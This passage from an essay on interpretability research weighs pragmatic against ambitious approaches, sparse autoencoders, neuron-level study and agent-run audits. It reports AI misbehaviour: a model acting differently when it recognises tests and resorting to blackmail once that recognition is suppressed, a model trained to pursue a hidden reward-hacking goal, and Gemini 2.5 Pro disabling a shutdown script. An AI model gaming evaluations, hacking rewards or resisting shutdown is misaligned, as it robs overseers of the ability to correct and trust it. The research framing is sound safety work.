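Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, in which researchers edited the record and let the model continue, work on the same principle. All of these methods depend on the important steps appearing in the text, which may be happening less often. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor,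 GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model leaves steps out of its text, researchers have to find them in its activations, where they face the first three difficulties again.

### Will a full explanation come in time?

*A Pragmatic Vision* announced that Neel Nanda's team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, summarised Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

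The argument behind this has three main premises. Fully explaining a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) would require explaining almost all of its computation. No existing method is on course to do that. The models that most need explaining may be only a few years away. If all three premises are right, a full explanation will come too late to help with those models.

To support the second premise, Google DeepMind cites self-repair, features spread over several layers, and the growing role of sampling and tool use. It also sees no sign that the errors of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) will disappear, or that models designed to be readable will become efficient enough to compete. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by reconstruction error and sparsity, but couldn't tell how a given reconstruction error would affect someone using one. The team learned more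 from practical tests. It had expected probes built from a few SAE features to hold up better on new kinds of data than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false.

Cammarata would reply that these errors come from rebuilding the network out of learned features. Studying the network's own neurons introduces no reconstruction error. He reports that neurons are about as readable in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, as in smaller ones, and he describes his retrained version of InceptionV1 as the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. This is a good answer to the problem of reconstruction error, but it helps much less with weak parts and long outputs, which are just as troublesome when every neuron has a clear label.

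The deadline is uncertain. Google DeepMind gives significant weight to the possibility that AI as capable as people across the board will arrive within two to five years. A method that came too late for the first such models could still be useful for later ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes that interpretability will succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful, and recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that nobody could see inside a network. Nanda's team says it would favour quick feedback even if it had 20 years, because long projects without it tend to drift. A wrong deadline would therefore undermine the argument about arriving in time, but not the team's advice to researchers.

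The first premise is true by definition, but not every purpose requires a full explanation. Partial explanations are better suited to finding problems than to ruling them out. Someone checking whether a model is deceiving its users might need to understand only a tiny fraction of the network to detect the deception. To conclude that the model is *not* deceiving them, they would also need a reason to think that nothing in the rest of the network could produce deception, which is much harder to establish.

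In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford defends the field against the charge that it has never improved anything. He cites a 2013 study that used a new attribution method to find a record-setting image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads, which led to better designs for a different type of language model.

I would put most of the remaining disagreement down to how research makes progress.

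In the comments on the forum version of *a pragmatic vision for interpretability*, one reader objected that asking in advance how a project will be useful steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could never have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps. A third had been sceptical of the field for years and thought its disappointments entirely foreseeable.

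*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the sharper objection that if researchers must beat simple methods that never look inside the model, the work that survives will be whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand more. Google DeepMind's partial answer is that a task can itself test understanding. For example, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. But work like ARC's on its 432-parameter network would fail any test of this kind for years, even if it were on the right track. The Google DeepMind team accepts that ambitious work might succeed with more time, and doesn't want it to stop. Its argument gives good reason to doubt that a full explanation will come soon, but weaker reason to think that nobody should be working towards one.

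Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding models' mechanisms fully, by breaking them into components and describing how those interact. He said that over the past year it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The first reasons he gives are that models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating and that their written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what they are doing. The team also continues to do basic science, but increasingly at levels of description other than circuits.

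### Under 0.01%, or 90%?

How much of a model remains to be explained depends on what counts as understanding. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote in response to Cammarata's essay that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles in one language model have a single main function.

The two figures measure different things, and both could be right. A visitor might learn the job titles of nine in ten employees at a large company without knowing how the company reached a particular decision. Hilton's figure has no agreed unit, so it is better read as an indication of scale than as a measurement. For a model with a trillion weights, 0.01% would be 100 million weights. ARC's strictest standard for understanding has so far been met by a network with 10 weights, so the estimate is too high by that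 standard.

### Handing the work to AI agents

Cammarata wants researchers to study a network as biologists study an organism, watching its parts at work and testing explanations with experiments "at agentic scale". AI agents, which can plan and run experiments on their own, would do most of this. They would help with the first difficulty because a large group of agents could study 286,000 neurons as an ordinary computing job, while the same work would take a person a lifetime.

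In the largest published effort, Tigges and colleagues used agents to describe the neurons of a 35-billion-parameter model. The team checked the descriptions by using them to recognise text that activates a neuron and to simulate its activations. A further check, input synthesis, uses a description to generate new text that should activate the neuron. This is useful because a description that only summarises old examples may fail on new ones.

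Other tests have used systems whose workings the experimenters already knew. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues (2023) gave language-model agents functions that they could run but not look inside. The agents chose inputs, formed and revised hypotheses, and sometimes worked out a function's structure. They tended to get a function's overall behaviour right but miss exceptions confined to a small range of inputs, which is the same kind of mistake as missing the Colorado neuron's tornadoes.

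In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent the model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models. The agent had to discover the model's hidden goal, and could talk to the model and look up its SAE features. It succeeded in 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. The researchers already knew the hidden goal, so they could check the agent's answers. People investigating a real fault would have to tell the successful reports from the rest without knowing the answer.

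Good descriptions of single parts also don't guarantee a good explanation of an output. If an explanation has ten steps and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. The University of Oxford describes a November 2026 survey that proposes judging explanations by five criteria: whether they identify the right processes, how complete they are, whether the findings stay consistent, whether tests can verify them, and how easily people can understand them. Checks on neuron descriptions mostly address whether they identify the right processes and whether tests can verify them. Ease of understanding may become the hardest criterion to satisfy, because nobody will read 286,000 descriptions. People will read an agent's summary instead, which is another reconstruction and could be unfaithful in all the ways that a circuit or a transcoder can.

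### Coarser accounts

Another response is to describe the model at a higher level, by what it represents or which persona it has adopted, without tracing how its parts produce either. Much of the work that Google DeepMind and Anthropic now favour takes this approach.

Google DeepMind's main example is an investigation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Anthropic's researchers. Its rate of misbehaviour on existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. The researchers took two contrasting prompts, one of which suggested a test, and used the difference between their activations as a direction for "this is an evaluation". When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Nanda (2025) stresses in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple technique worked better than more complex ones,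 including sparse autoencoders.

The result explains the perfect score at the level of concepts. The model behaved well partly because it represented the situation as a test. The result doesn't explain which details of the prompt led to that representation or how the representation changed the model's decision. Without knowing those steps, it's harder to be sure that the direction represents only evaluation. Several other directions stopped the model from writing that it was in a test but didn't lead it to blackmail, so removing the written suspicion isn't enough to produce it. The direction that did lead to blackmail could have had side effects.

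Anthropic has published several accounts of this type. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's interpretability papers, lists one from April 2026 showing that Sonnet 4.5 has representations of emotion concepts that influence its outputs. In another, from December 2025, researchers trained language models to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. The J++ lens is also of this type. As Ayonrinde and Lindsey note, it is still a single linear map at each layer, so one matrix represents everything the later layers typically do with an activation.

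The coarsest explanations don't look inside the model. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers added an instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always allowed it. This explains the behaviour well and took far less work than finding a circuit would have, but it was possible only because the model wrote down what confused it.

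Coarse accounts work well even when individual parts are weak. If the 1,000 parts in the earlier example all write along the same direction in the residual stream, their contributions add up, and a single measurement of the stream captures the whole 5 points, although no individual part would have stood out. But the measurement doesn't show which parts contributed. If 300 of them respond to the city's name and 700 to the rest of the sentence, the total doesn't show that split, so nobody could use it to predict what the model will do when the sentence changes.
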